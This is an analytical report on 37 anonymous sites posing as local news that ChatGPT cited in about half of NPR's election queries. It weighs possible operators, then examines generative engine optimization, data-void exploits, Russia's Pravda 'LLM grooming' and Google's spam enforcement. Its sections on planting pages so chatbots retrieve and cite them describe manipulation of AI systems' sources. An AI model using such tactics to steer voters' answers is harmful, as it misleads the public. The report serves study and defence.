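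Company records and advertising data have pointed to the political connections of similar outlets before. Washington Examiner's *‘Local independent’ pro-redistricting outlet in Virginia is owned by Democrats* used District of Columbia records to show that a partner at Elias Law Group, a leading Democratic firm, was the "incorporator" of American Independent Media, meaning the person who filed the papers to create the company. Lawyers often do this for clients, so the record shows a connection to Democratic politics but not who funds the outlet. Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) described a leaky advertising portal that suggested ties between a quasi-local news site and a liberal group with undisclosed donors. The 37 sites have no known company and no known ads, so for now they can't be traced in either of these ways, or through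 Meta's ad records, which led to One Nation.

The list of candidates may be a better lead. The ten House candidates reveal little, because anyone can look up which races are competitive. Five city council candidates in Michigan and judges in nonpartisan contests are much odder choices. Whoever picked them may have used a list of endorsements by a state party, a union or an issue group, and a reporter could compare the network's candidates with such lists. The choice of candidates can also hint at what an operator wants. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) analyzed at least 686 automated accounts on X that posed as conservatives. The accounts attacked Republicans in primaries and Democrats in general elections, which suggests that the operator favored certain Republicans and didn't just want the party to win.

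The speed of the setup also fits a vendor, such as a marketing or technology firm that builds such sites for clients. If a vendor is responsible, identifying it would still leave the sponsor unknown. Investigators of pro-China sites have repeatedly had this problem. Google Cloud found that at least 72 suspected fake news sites drew content from a server registered to Haixun, a public relations firm, but for some time could say only that the campaign had used infrastructure linked to the firm. Citizen Lab's *Paperwall* (2024) started from six fake Italian news sites exposed by the newspaper Il Foglio and expanded the group to 74 domains using overlaps in the system that directs browsers to the right server. Checking who ran them was a separate task. An earlier report on similar sites had named another firm, Haimai, because it advertised that clients could publish press releases on them.

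Tying a client to the content is even harder. Graphika's *Glass Onion*, an investigation of 43 domains, matched some articles to contracts between local Chinese government bodies and public relations firms, but found nothing linking other articles to any government or company. A contract like these would be proof of a sponsor, but none has been found for the 37 sites. A vendor may also have built the sites without a client, to show future customers what it can do.

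A lone supporter could also have built the 37 sites, since one person has built an election site that chatbots cite often. Ben Torres Ezrick, who has worked in technology for years, designed the Ballot Brief with chatbots in mind and used AI agents to compile its profiles of thousands of candidates. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in the Washington Post article *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to their election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Ezrick runs it under his own name. His last job was as chief marketing officer of the video service Rumble, which Werdmuller (2026) calls far-right in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. The Ballot Brief has no known connection to the 37 sites.

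The case for a foreign operator is weaker. The 37 sites mostly praise candidates and link to voting records, and it is hard to see why a foreign government would care about a Michigan city council. Known Russian efforts have instead spread invented scandals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a video that appeared online on 20 October and accused Talarico of misconduct. It describes the video as Russia-linked and probably AI-generated. Russian operations have also spread such stories through fake American local papers like the "Boston Times" and, according to Lawfare, the "Flagstaff Post".

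A domestic opponent might have run the sites so that their exposure would embarrass Democrats. That would have been a strange risk to take, because the sites promoted Democrats for more than six weeks before NPR's story, and nobody could be sure the story would come. Showing that an opponent was responsible would require specific evidence, such as payments from an opposing group. Evidence of a foreign operator might be a server reused from an earlier operation. VisionHeight has published case studies on Chinese espionage and on the hacking group Berserk Bear, so it was well placed to notice a reused server, but Bot Mutiny's account mentions no such match.

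The sites' openness to AI crawlers doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes an influence operation in which 98% of the audited pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, and Acutus also allowed AI crawlers. The categories can also overlap, because a single American can run a network from abroad. Dawn reported that John Mark Dougan, a former US marine who had fled to Russia while facing charges in Florida, owned a network of dozens of fake American local news sites in 2024.

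An allied group, or a vendor working for one, still seems the most likely operator, mainly because the sites promote minor candidates few others would bother with. A lone supporter with local connections would explain those choices nearly as well. Two days after NPR's story, Smith wrote that the people running the network remained unidentified, and no later report naming them has turned up. The registrar's customer records are the most direct way to find out who ordered the domains, though the account could be in a vendor's name.

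## How the sites were built for AI systems to read

Whoever built the 37 sites seems to have expected programs to read them. NPR noticed that the sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, that many articles consist of questions and answers, that every site has an llms.txt file listing its articles in plain text, and that the *Kalamazoo Beacon* labels its articles as news in its source code. Research on AI citations gives little support to the idea that these features got the sites into ChatGPT's answers. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT may have had few other pages to cite.

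### Generative engine optimization

Features like these are part of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping web pages so that AI systems retrieve and cite them. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the name in a paper first released in November 2023. Political operatives often call it answer engine optimization (AEO).

Search engine optimization, the older trade, tries to move a page up a list of links from which a person picks one. A chatbot's user sees a finished answer with a few links attached, so a page has to get through several steps before anyone sees it. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

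P(cited) = P(the chatbot searches) × P(it retrieves the page, if it searches) × P(it cites the page, if it retrieves it)

A rewrite can raise the last factor but lower the middle one, so that the page gets fewer citations. Most GEO experiments measure only the last factor, because the researchers give the model a fixed set of pages.

Spam is harder to separate from GEO, since both try to influence the same AI systems. Martinez proposes four tests for honest optimization: the facts stay true, the statistics and references are genuine, the page contains no hidden commands to the model, and it discloses its commercial intent and treats competitors fairly. Nobody has reported false facts or hidden commands on the 37 sites. They fail on disclosure, which is unrelated to page formatting.

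Optimizing websites for AI systems is now ordinary campaign work. A spokesperson for the Senate Republicans' campaign committee told NOTUS that any campaign ignoring chatbots "is at risk of falling behind." The two chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign have built a tool, Caucus AI, that records chatbots' answers about candidates and the sources they use.

### What the four features do

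The crawler permissions are in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. A crawler that follows the rules may fetch anything the file doesn't forbid, so a site can admit AI crawlers without mentioning them. Explicitly allowing them makes a practical difference only if the file's other rules would block them.

Most websites do not fully block AI crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal* (2026) cites a count in which 10.6% of the top million sites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites earlier work that found a small but growing number of sites inviting AI crawlers by name. These invitations may not be deliberate, because many site owners copy their robots.txt file or get it from their website platform.

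Newspapers are much more restrictive. *Who sets the consent signal* cites another comparison, in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. Some of those news sites may bar only training crawlers, so the 60.0% figure may overstate how much journalism is missing from ChatGPT's search answers. But Stocktonia reports that the team behind CampSight, Run for Something's system, found that popular chatbots often left out paywalled publications and news companies that had sued AI firms. The permissions on the 37 sites may therefore have mattered mainly because some of their competitors were unavailable to chatbots.

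The common question-and-answer format puts a likely question next to a short reply, so a program can match the question to a user's query and extract the reply. In one large sample of commercial web pages, described below, 43% of pages from the top quarter of websites by citations had a block of frequently asked questions (FAQs), compared with 23% from the bottom quarter.

An llms.txt file is rarer. It sits in a website's main folder and contains a heading, usually a short description, and lists of links. It is meant to help an AI system find its way around the site without crawling everything. Despite the similar name, it has none of the functions of robots.txt. The file "grants nothing and blocks nothing," according to Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of the web.

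Estimates of how many sites have an llms.txt file range from under 0.005% of all websites, by a count from the search analytics company Sistrix, to 28% of the 137,210 domains in Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites*. The samples explain much of the gap. Ahrefs sells search optimization tools and studied domains that use its own analytics, whose owners are unusually likely to add such a file. Alisha Ukani, a researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites don't have these files, which is true on either estimate. All 37 sites have one, which suggests that they came from the same template.

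The news label is probably structured data, a standard vocabulary that publishers put in a page's code so that programs can distinguish an article from a recipe, for example. Real newspapers use such labels too. Whoever writes the page chooses the label, and nobody checks it. Bot Mutiny mentions it only for the *Beacon*, so it is unclear how many other sites have it.

### Whether ChatGPT uses llms.txt

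OpenAI's crawlers sometimes fetch llms.txt files, but no one has shown that the files affect what ChatGPT cites. In May 2026, 97% of the files that Ahrefs found received no requests. Of the requests that the other files received, 1.1% came from retrieval bots, which fetch pages to answer users' questions, and 4.51% came from GPTBot, according to PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests*. Website audit tools from the search optimization industry, which recommends the files, made 21% of the requests, according to Search Engine Journal's breakdown of the same data.

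Smaller measurements also show that AI crawlers rarely read llms.txt. EZY Research placed valid llms.txt files on 83 real sites for twelve weeks in 2026 and logged every visit by the main AI crawlers. OpenAI's crawler read llms.txt 7 times and robots.txt 3,990 times, according to the marketing agency Something Inc. Complete SEO's *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files* reports data from an llms.txt plugin. GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search, were the bots most likely to request the file, but they did so on only a small fraction of the sites they crawled. ChatGPT-User, which opens pages while a user waits, hardly ever requested it.

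Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on llms.txt in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*. Most of them work at Google, which has said that its search engine ignores the file for ranking. They describe a test in which 15 AI tools each received a web address three times, and none ever requested llms.txt. They also cite a survey of nearly 300,000 domains that detected no citation advantage for the sites with the file, about 10% of the total, though a snapshot can't rule out a small effect. In a small pilot of their own, they varied the file and kept the model's other evidence fixed, but the model didn't search the web. They found no study in which the model did its own searching and only the file changed.

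The llms.txt files on the 37 sites list their articles, so a crawler that fetched one could have discovered articles it hadn't already found. A sitemap, a much older kind of file, does the same job. The sites' server logs would show whether OpenAI's crawlers ever requested llms.txt, but only the operator and the hosting company are likely to have those logs.

VisionHeight's report showed one of the sites on the first page of Google results in early October, above Ballotpedia, a nonprofit reference site on elections. Google ignores llms.txt for ranking, so the file can't have put the site there.

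### What studies of GEO have found

Much of GEO's reputation comes from a claim in the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that it can raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. For each of 10,000 questions, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results and tested nine ways of rewriting one of them. Adding quotations worked best, raising the page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. This measure gives more weight to text near the top of the answer. Martinez stresses that the model was given the page. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a chatbot would have found the page on its own.

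Later tests found less benefit. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Puerto and colleagues, covered about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents in six subject areas. Three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area showed a significant benefit, and none of those was in question answering, the task closest to what a voter does with ChatGPT. Several methods lowered a page's rank. Gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method. Moving a page higher in the material that the model reads helped more than most rewrites.

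SAGEO Arena, a 2026 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, restored the retrieval step, using 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Optimizing only the body text cut pages' presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and in the re-ranked top 10 by 16%, and it cut their final citations by 6%. The optimized pages lost more at retrieval than they gained afterwards.

Two large studies from 2026 examined citations by commercial chatbots rather than these laboratory systems, and both are relevant to the question-and-answer format. In *What Drives AI Citations*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. The questions concerned home internet service and a niche of business software. Across all websites in the home internet data, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Among pages of the same website,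 they had 3.4% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The apparent benefit arose because popular sites use FAQ blocks more and also get more citations for other reasons. Structured data, which is probably the form of the *Beacon*'s news label, showed the same pattern, with 7.5% more citations across websites and no significant effect within them.

How closely a page matched the question did predict how often it was cited. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to the users' questions had 15.5% more citations overall and 9.5% more from ChatGPT alone. A closer match in the title made no difference for ChatGPT, probably because it rewrites the question before it searches.

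When Chen and Koudas sent the questions to ChatGPT's model again and recorded its searches, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, and page features explained 2.8%. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because ChatGPT can't cite a page from a search that didn't return it. Still, the figures suggest that whether a page is cited depends more on retrieval than on the page's features. On average, the model consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it had ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. The model was a small one that developers use, so ChatGPT itself may behave differently.

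Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models*, reached much the same result with about two million citations and 10,042 pages, again on business software. Pages that matched the questions one standard deviation better received roughly 30% more citations, while pages with an FAQ section received about 5% more on the study's scale. Moore and Dunne work for a company that sells services in this field, which if anything makes the small FAQ figure more believable.

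A page's content still matters. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 949 pairs of pages that a search had returned for the same question, one cited and one not. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page lacked the information needed to answer the question. Technical faults, such as text that a program couldn't extract, accounted for 23.6%. Only 5.4% of the uncited pages had the right information but presented it badly. Fixing a page's particular fault raised citation rates by a relative 15 to 40%, so optimization can work, though mostly by supplying missing information.

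For the 37 sites, the subject of the articles probably mattered more than their format. A *Beacon* article on McCann's plans for the cost of living would closely match a question about which candidates care about affordability, whether or not the writer arranged it as questions and answers. The question-and-answer format may help indirectly if it leads the writer to cover what voters ask. But these studies used shoppers' and business buyers' questions, and the results could differ for political ones.

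### A shortage of other pages

A data void is a question with so little written about it online that a few new pages can dominate the search results. Golebiewski and boyd, who studied data voids in search engines, described how people exploit them. For example, people publish false accounts of breaking news before reliable ones exist. They also coin a phrase, publish many pages about it, and encourage others to search for it.

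Elections create such gaps even when no one coins a phrase. Few pages are likely to discuss a House challenger's position on affordability in detail, and fewer still discuss a city council candidate. An operator can also predict the questions months ahead, because the offices, names and election date are public.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how easily a page gets into chatbots' answers when nothing else on the web covers its subject. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, and collected 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of them, nearly always as a citation.

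How easily search engines could find the page made the largest difference. The researchers put some pages on an established website, some on new domains that they submitted to Google by hand, and some on new domains that they left for search engines to discover. Pages in the last group never appeared in any answer. ChatGPT's rate for pages on the submitted domains was 42.9% 25 days after publication. The 37 sites were also on new domains, and they were a little over five weeks old when ChatGPT cited them in about half of NPR's responses. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the experiment shows that a new website can do this well with only one page on each question.

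The experiment also tested GEO. In a preliminary analysis of pages that ChatGPT had or hadn't retrieved, five features were associated with more retrieval or citation: accurate technical terms, statistics, references in the text, an early summary and safety advice. Guerra and colleagues put all five on 46 of their pages and none on the other ten. The features made no detectable difference. The estimated odds ratio was 0.91, where 1 means no effect, and the results ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds but not a smaller effect. The researchers didn't test llms.txt or the question-and-answer format. All the pages had a permissive robots.txt file, including those that never appeared, so admitting AI crawlers is not enough to get cited.

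These results fit the network quite well. The one large reservation is that the invented claims were complete voids, whereas a competitive House race gets some coverage, though it is thin. McCann had a legislative record and a campaign of his own, and the district has local newsrooms, so ChatGPT could have found something else to cite. Nobody has published a count of the sources available to it. The case for a void is stronger for the five Michigan city council candidates, for whom ChatGPT cited the network every time.

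All 37 sites had an llms.txt file, yet about half of ChatGPT's responses to NPR's questions cited none of them. A feature that all the sites share can't explain why ChatGPT cited the network in some answers but not others. The difference could come from the amount of competing coverage, which varies from race to race, or from the wording of the questions. It could also be chance, because NPR ran each question only once.

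### The Pravda network

Researchers have already had this argument about a much bigger operation, the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that republishes false claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2026) cites a count of 182 domains and roughly 3.6 million articles a year. At that rate, the network publishes as many articles in an hour and a half as the 37 sites had probably published by the end of October.

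In March 2025 NewsGuard, where Sadeghi then worked, tested ten leading chatbots on claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. NewsGuard attributed this to "LLM grooming", flooding the web with material so that language models are trained on it or retrieve it. The intention is fairly clear. John Mark Dougan, the former marine who ran fake American newspapers from Russia, told a Moscow audience that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

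Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times from each city, and collected 416 responses. Only 5% supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and four of the 34 used the link to support the falsehood.

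Those 34 responses all came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's prompts, and 20 from prompts that the researchers wrote to match specific Pravda stories. Three broader prompts, on claims that reputable media had widely debunked, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if flooding the web had worked, the links should have turned up across all kinds of prompts. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

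The criticism of NewsGuard's method is fair, and the one-third figure is probably too high for ordinary use. Even on NewsGuard's own prompts, about 9% of the responses in the later audit linked to Pravda. But the argument for a void is also incomplete, because a prompt written to match a Pravda story will tend to retrieve that story even where other coverage exists. Either a shortage of pages or a close match could therefore explain why the prompts were narrow, and 13 prompts are too few to show which does.

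The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) also holds that chatbots do well on heavily covered events, such as the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, and fail where credible coverage is thin. In one example, several chatbots repeated Russian media reports about the death of a Danish F-16 instructor who never existed. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) combines the two ideas by describing grooming as an attempt to target data voids.

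That combination also seems to describe the 37 sites best. Somebody deliberately wrote for chatbots, and ChatGPT cited the pages largely because little else covered the subject. The comparison with Pravda shouldn't go further, because no one has reported false claims on the 37 sites and their operator published perhaps 590 articles in all, too few to flood the web. Guerra and colleagues' results with single pages suggest that the operator didn't need that kind of volume.

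### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out whether the sites were cited because of their features or because there was little other coverage, researchers would have to change one factor while holding the other fixed. Comparing a well-covered candidate with an obscure one isn't enough, because the candidates also differ in other ways. Guerra and colleagues give this as their reason for not attempting that comparison, and suggest keeping the topic as constant as possible.

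Researchers could do that by keeping the questions the same and changing which pages are available to answer them. They could choose several dozen harmless local questions with little coverage, such as the history of a town's bridges, and publish two accurate sites on each with the same facts. Only one of the two would have the llms.txt file, the named crawler permissions, the question-and-answer format and the news labels. After a few weeks, independent publishers would add good pages on a random half of the questions.

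| What changes | Expected if the features matter | Expected if the void matters |
|---|---|---|
| One site has the features, its twin doesn't | ChatGPT cites the site with them more often | it cites both about equally |
| Other publishers add good pages | the site with the features loses few citations | both sites lose many |

Both effects could be real, and the design would measure the size of each. The questions that got no new pages would be a control, needed because ChatGPT's citations change a good deal within weeks even when the pages stay the same. Each question would also need several wordings and repeated runs, and Martinez suggests starting with seven or eight runs. Adding the features one at a time would take many more questions, but it would test llms.txt by itself in live searches.

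An easier check could use the real sites. Anyone could use OpenAI's developer tool to rerun NPR's questions with all 37 domains excluded and see what the model cites instead. If it found equally detailed pages on the same candidates, that would be evidence against the void explanation. If it cited only a line or two from a voter guide, or found nothing on affordability, a shortage of pages would be the likelier reason ChatGPT cited the *Beacon*. The developer tool may not search exactly as ChatGPT does. The check also gets less informative with time, because newspapers have published more about these races since October.

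## How often ChatGPT cited the sites, and why Google's products did not

ChatGPT linked to the network in 19 of its 37 answers to NPR, and Google's products never did. This is good evidence that ChatGPT often linked to the sites when asked about the candidates they promoted. It is weaker evidence that Google's products choose sources better, because those products share the same search rankings and Google took action against at least one of the sites, possibly before NPR ran its test.

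### NPR's test

NPR wrote 37 questions and ran each once on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. Bot Mutiny quotes only one question, about which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district "care about affordability".

| Product | Links to the network | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19 of 37 answers | 17 linked to a site posing as a local news outlet, 2 to a state-level site |
| Gemini | none | declined to answer 7 questions |
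| Google search | none on the first page | later pages not reported |
| AI Overview, Google's AI summary above the search results | none | number of questions that produced a summary not reported |

The 17 and the 2 add up to 19, which leaves none for the opinion sites. Yet each of the ten House candidates has both an opinion site and a lookalike newspaper, probably run by the same operator, so the two can be roughly compared. Unless some answers linked to both kinds, ChatGPT cited the lookalike every time it cited either. The lookalikes may have been cited because they resemble newspapers or because their content fits the questions better. The *Kalamazoo Beacon* sets out Sean McCann's policy positions, which match a question about affordability better than an article urging people to vote for him. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask questions that the opinion articles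 answer better, such as why a voter should support McCann.

ChatGPT cited the network every time for the five Michigan city council candidates, which may raise the overall rate. If NPR asked one question about each and counted all five among the 37, ChatGPT cited the network in 14 of the other 32 answers, or 44%.

### How precise "about half" is

Nineteen out of 37 is 51%. Chance has a lot of room in a sample this small, and a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, shows how much:

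(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 19/37, n is 37 and z is 1.96, which gives 51% plus or minus 15 points. If NPR had asked many more questions of the same kind, ChatGPT would probably have cited the network in about 36% to 67% of its answers.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 37 answers as independent. Several questions presumably concerned the same race, and if ChatGPT's search finds the *Beacon* for one question about McCann, it will tend to find it for the next. In the extreme case, all the questions about a race have the same outcome, and the effective sample size is the number of races. Citations in five races out of ten would then give a range of 24% to 76%.

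NPR noted that a chatbot can answer the same question quite differently the next time. Much of this variation averages out over 37 questions, so it affects the overall rate far less than the result for any single candidate. After OpenAI replied to its request for comment, NPR ran one query five times, and ChatGPT linked to the *Beacon* in all five answers. By the same formula, the true rate for that query is 57% or more, so the link was not a chance result. But NPR presumably picked a query that had already produced the link, and answers to the other questions may be less consistent.

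The choice of questions limits the result more than chance does. NPR knew which sites it was looking for and asked about races they covered. The ten lookalike newspapers cover ten of the 435 House districts. A random sample of voters' questions would mostly concern other districts, or polling places and deadlines, so the network would appear in far fewer answers. NPR's rate estimates how often a voter in one of the affected races might see the sites cited.

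ChatGPT may also have saved information about that voter. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six language models questions about the midterms with fixed search results, and changed only a short note about the user, like those chatbots save as memory. Over 3,000 trials, a note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user was a Republican, or distrusted mainstream media, shifted the citations to the right. The distrust note also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. Bot Mutiny doesn't describe the account that NPR used, so saved information could have made ChatGPT cite the sites more or less often.

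Small technical differences can affect citations just as much. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines a public service in Iceland that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of a referendum on whether to resume accession talks. A Gemini model searched the web for 287 questions and never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. In another run a few days apart, with the same questions and nearly the same instructions, the same model had to return its citations as a structured list, and it cited RÚV 50 times. Anyone who repeats NPR's test through a developer tool could therefore get a very different rate even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

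### Citation, wording and ranking

NPR's count of 19 covers only the links, not whether the sites affected the answers. A site can appear as a source without changing the answer, or it can change the wording or the order of the candidates.

There is a little evidence on whether the *Beacon* influenced ChatGPT's wording. The original answer described McCann as having the "Most detailed published affordability plan." All five repeats linked to the *Beacon*, but only some used that description, so the link alone doesn't produce it. The *Beacon* may still have contributed, because it publishes only about McCann's plans, and ChatGPT may have mistaken the amount of coverage for detail in the plan itself. But McCann's campaign may really have published the most detailed plan in the race, in which case the description was right and might have appeared without the *Beacon*.

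The only evidence on ranking is one answer that put McCann first. Bot Mutiny doesn't give the order of the candidates in the repeats, or in the other 18 answers that cited the network. In a race with two main candidates, a random order would put each first half the time. The question also favors candidates with a lot of material about affordability. Detecting an effect on ranking would require comparing many answers with and without the network's sites, which could be done by rerunning the questions with the 37 domains excluded.

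A larger study suggests that the pages anyone can publish, such as Reddit threads and personal blogs, often have little to do with the wording of the answers that cite them. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, wrote 20 questions on policy and ideology and asked them about five US parties and nine Japanese ones. They put each question five times to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with web search turned on, and collected 4,200 answers. For each cited page, they compared its sentences with those in the answer and recorded the closest match in meaning. The strongest matches came disproportionately from official party websites and from government and academic sources, while pages that anyone can publish were more prominent among the weak matches.

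The measure has limits, since two texts can match because both repeat a well-known fact, and a page can affect the order of the candidates even if none of its sentences appear in the answer. Mochizuki and colleagues might also have missed a site like the *Beacon*. They had two AI models sort publishers by web address and registration data, and settled disagreements by hand. A site with a newspaper's name could easily have passed as a media organization, which they treat as harder to publish in than a blog.

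### Earlier audits of political sources

ChatGPT's result is surprising, because on several measures OpenAI's models had been at least as careful about political sources as Google's.

| Audit | Subject | Measure | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki and colleagues, September 2025 | US parties' positions | citations of pages anyone can publish | at most 8% | 31% |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, 2026 | politics | citations of AI-generated pages | 1.4% | 1.8% |
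| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | voting procedures in ten states | citations of government sources | 95% | 38% |
| NPR, October 2026 | mostly House candidates | answers citing the network | 51% | 0% |

In the first of these audits, official party websites supplied 61% to 63% of each model's citations in answers about Japanese parties. For US parties, the share was only 44% for OpenAI's model, 28% for Anthropic's and 27% for Google's, so these answers cited other sites more often. Many of the other citations from Google's model were to platforms such as Reddit. OpenAI's model cited more government, academic and media sources, and at most 8% of its citations were to pages that anyone can publish.

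OpenAI's model also did well on obscure parties. More than 90% of its citations for the Libertarian Party and the Constitution Party were to official party sites. So even when other coverage is scarce, a model doesn't have to cite a dubious source if the question names a party that has its own website. The question NPR quoted names a district and leaves ChatGPT to find the candidates. Bot Mutiny doesn't report how often ChatGPT linked to the candidates' own websites alongside the network.

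*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) compared how often search chatbots cite AI-generated pages. On politics, the shares for ChatGPT and Gemini were small and nearly equal, while Microsoft's Copilot reached 6.5%. If the 37 sites consist of AI-written text, these results don't suggest that Gemini was much better than ChatGPT at avoiding it.

The most informative contrast is with *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), which asked six models about voting procedures in ten states, including Michigan, and also tested them with leading questions about disputed claims. On procedures, 95% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went to government sources, and none of the six models tended to cite partisan ones. State officials publish mail-ballot deadlines, but no government office compares candidates' plans for the cost of living, so ChatGPT had no official page to prefer when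 NPR asked about affordability. De la Fuente and colleagues sensibly warned against extending their findings to very local or little-covered controversies.

Other audits were less favorable. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026 and found that they directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. By contrast, de la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers on procedures accurate and complete. These tests used different questions and standards, so their headline rates are not directly comparable. All of these audits took place before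 the 37 sites existed.

### Why Google's products cited none

Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini. Even if all seven of Gemini's refusals fell on questions for which ChatGPT cited the network, there would still be 12 questions for which ChatGPT cited it and Gemini answered without citing it, and none the other way round. If the two were equally likely to cite the network, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tests. The real odds are less extreme because questions about the same race aren't independent. Gemini's true citation rate could be as high as 11% by the Wilson formula, but it is still very unlikely to be near half.

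Gemini also tends to cite more pages than ChatGPT, so a lack of space doesn't explain why it left out the sites. On questions about consumer and business services, Chen and Koudas found that Gemini cited an average of 10.1 pages per answer and ChatGPT only 2.0. De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar gap on voting questions, with about nine citations for Gemini and three for ChatGPT. If Gemini cited pages at that rate for NPR, its 30 answers contained roughly 300 links. ChatGPT included the network among a handful of links in about half its answers.

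The most likely reason is something Google did in its search engine. In early October, VisionHeight had found one of the sites on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia. A Google spokesperson, Davis Thompson, told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation in this instance and taken "swift action." Thompson added that Google's generative AI features rely on its search rankings, which are "designed to show high quality content and block spam and abuse." One penalty could therefore have removed a site from the ordinary results, the AI Overview and Gemini together, so the zeros for the three products are closer to a single finding than to three independent ones.

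Bot Mutiny does not say when Google took that action. If it was before 22 October, spam enforcement probably explains much of NPR's result. If Google acted only after NPR or VisionHeight contacted it, the sites were still eligible to appear during the test, and ordinary ranking must have kept them off the first page. It is also unclear whether Google penalized one site or all 37. Searching Google within each domain would show which sites are no longer in its index, though sites that Google has only ranked lower would still appear.

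Google also hasn't named the violation. Its published definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates that wording to 15 May 2026 and explains that it extended existing rules, such as the one on "scaled content abuse", without adding new ones. Dozens of new sites full of similar articles might well break that rule. But the rules are about methods, so a single, carefully written fake newspaper might break none of them.

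The count of zero citations for AI Overviews is the hardest to interpret, because Google may not have shown any overviews. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in a quick check that Google's default search left out AI text on election questions, while Gemini and the chatbot-like AI Mode answered them. On 9 September, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Google was adding official voting information to its AI products, including AI Overviews, so some election searches may have produced an overview by October. Google's own descriptions of when overviews appear aren't a reliable guide. The ADM+S Centre analyzed more than 17,000 Google results in Australia in 2025 and found a "more complex deployment in practice" than Google had described when it said overviews don't appear for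 news searches.

Gemini's seven refusals are probably a remnant of an older policy. Before the 2024 elections, Google restricted Gemini's responses to election questions and applied similar limits to AI Overviews. Refusals account for at most seven of Gemini's 37 results, so they can't be the main reason Gemini did not cite the sites.

ChatGPT uses outside search companies and OpenAI's own crawler, so a penalty at Google doesn't necessarily affect what it cites. The earlier audits show no general preference for good sources at Google, so a penalty better explains the difference between the products.

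### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson, Nate Evans, told NPR that ChatGPT's search tools "cite from a range of sources so people can explore" and judge for themselves. But the sites give people little to judge by. A reader of the *Beacon* can see that it covers only McCann but can't find out who runs it, and NPR's reporters couldn't either.

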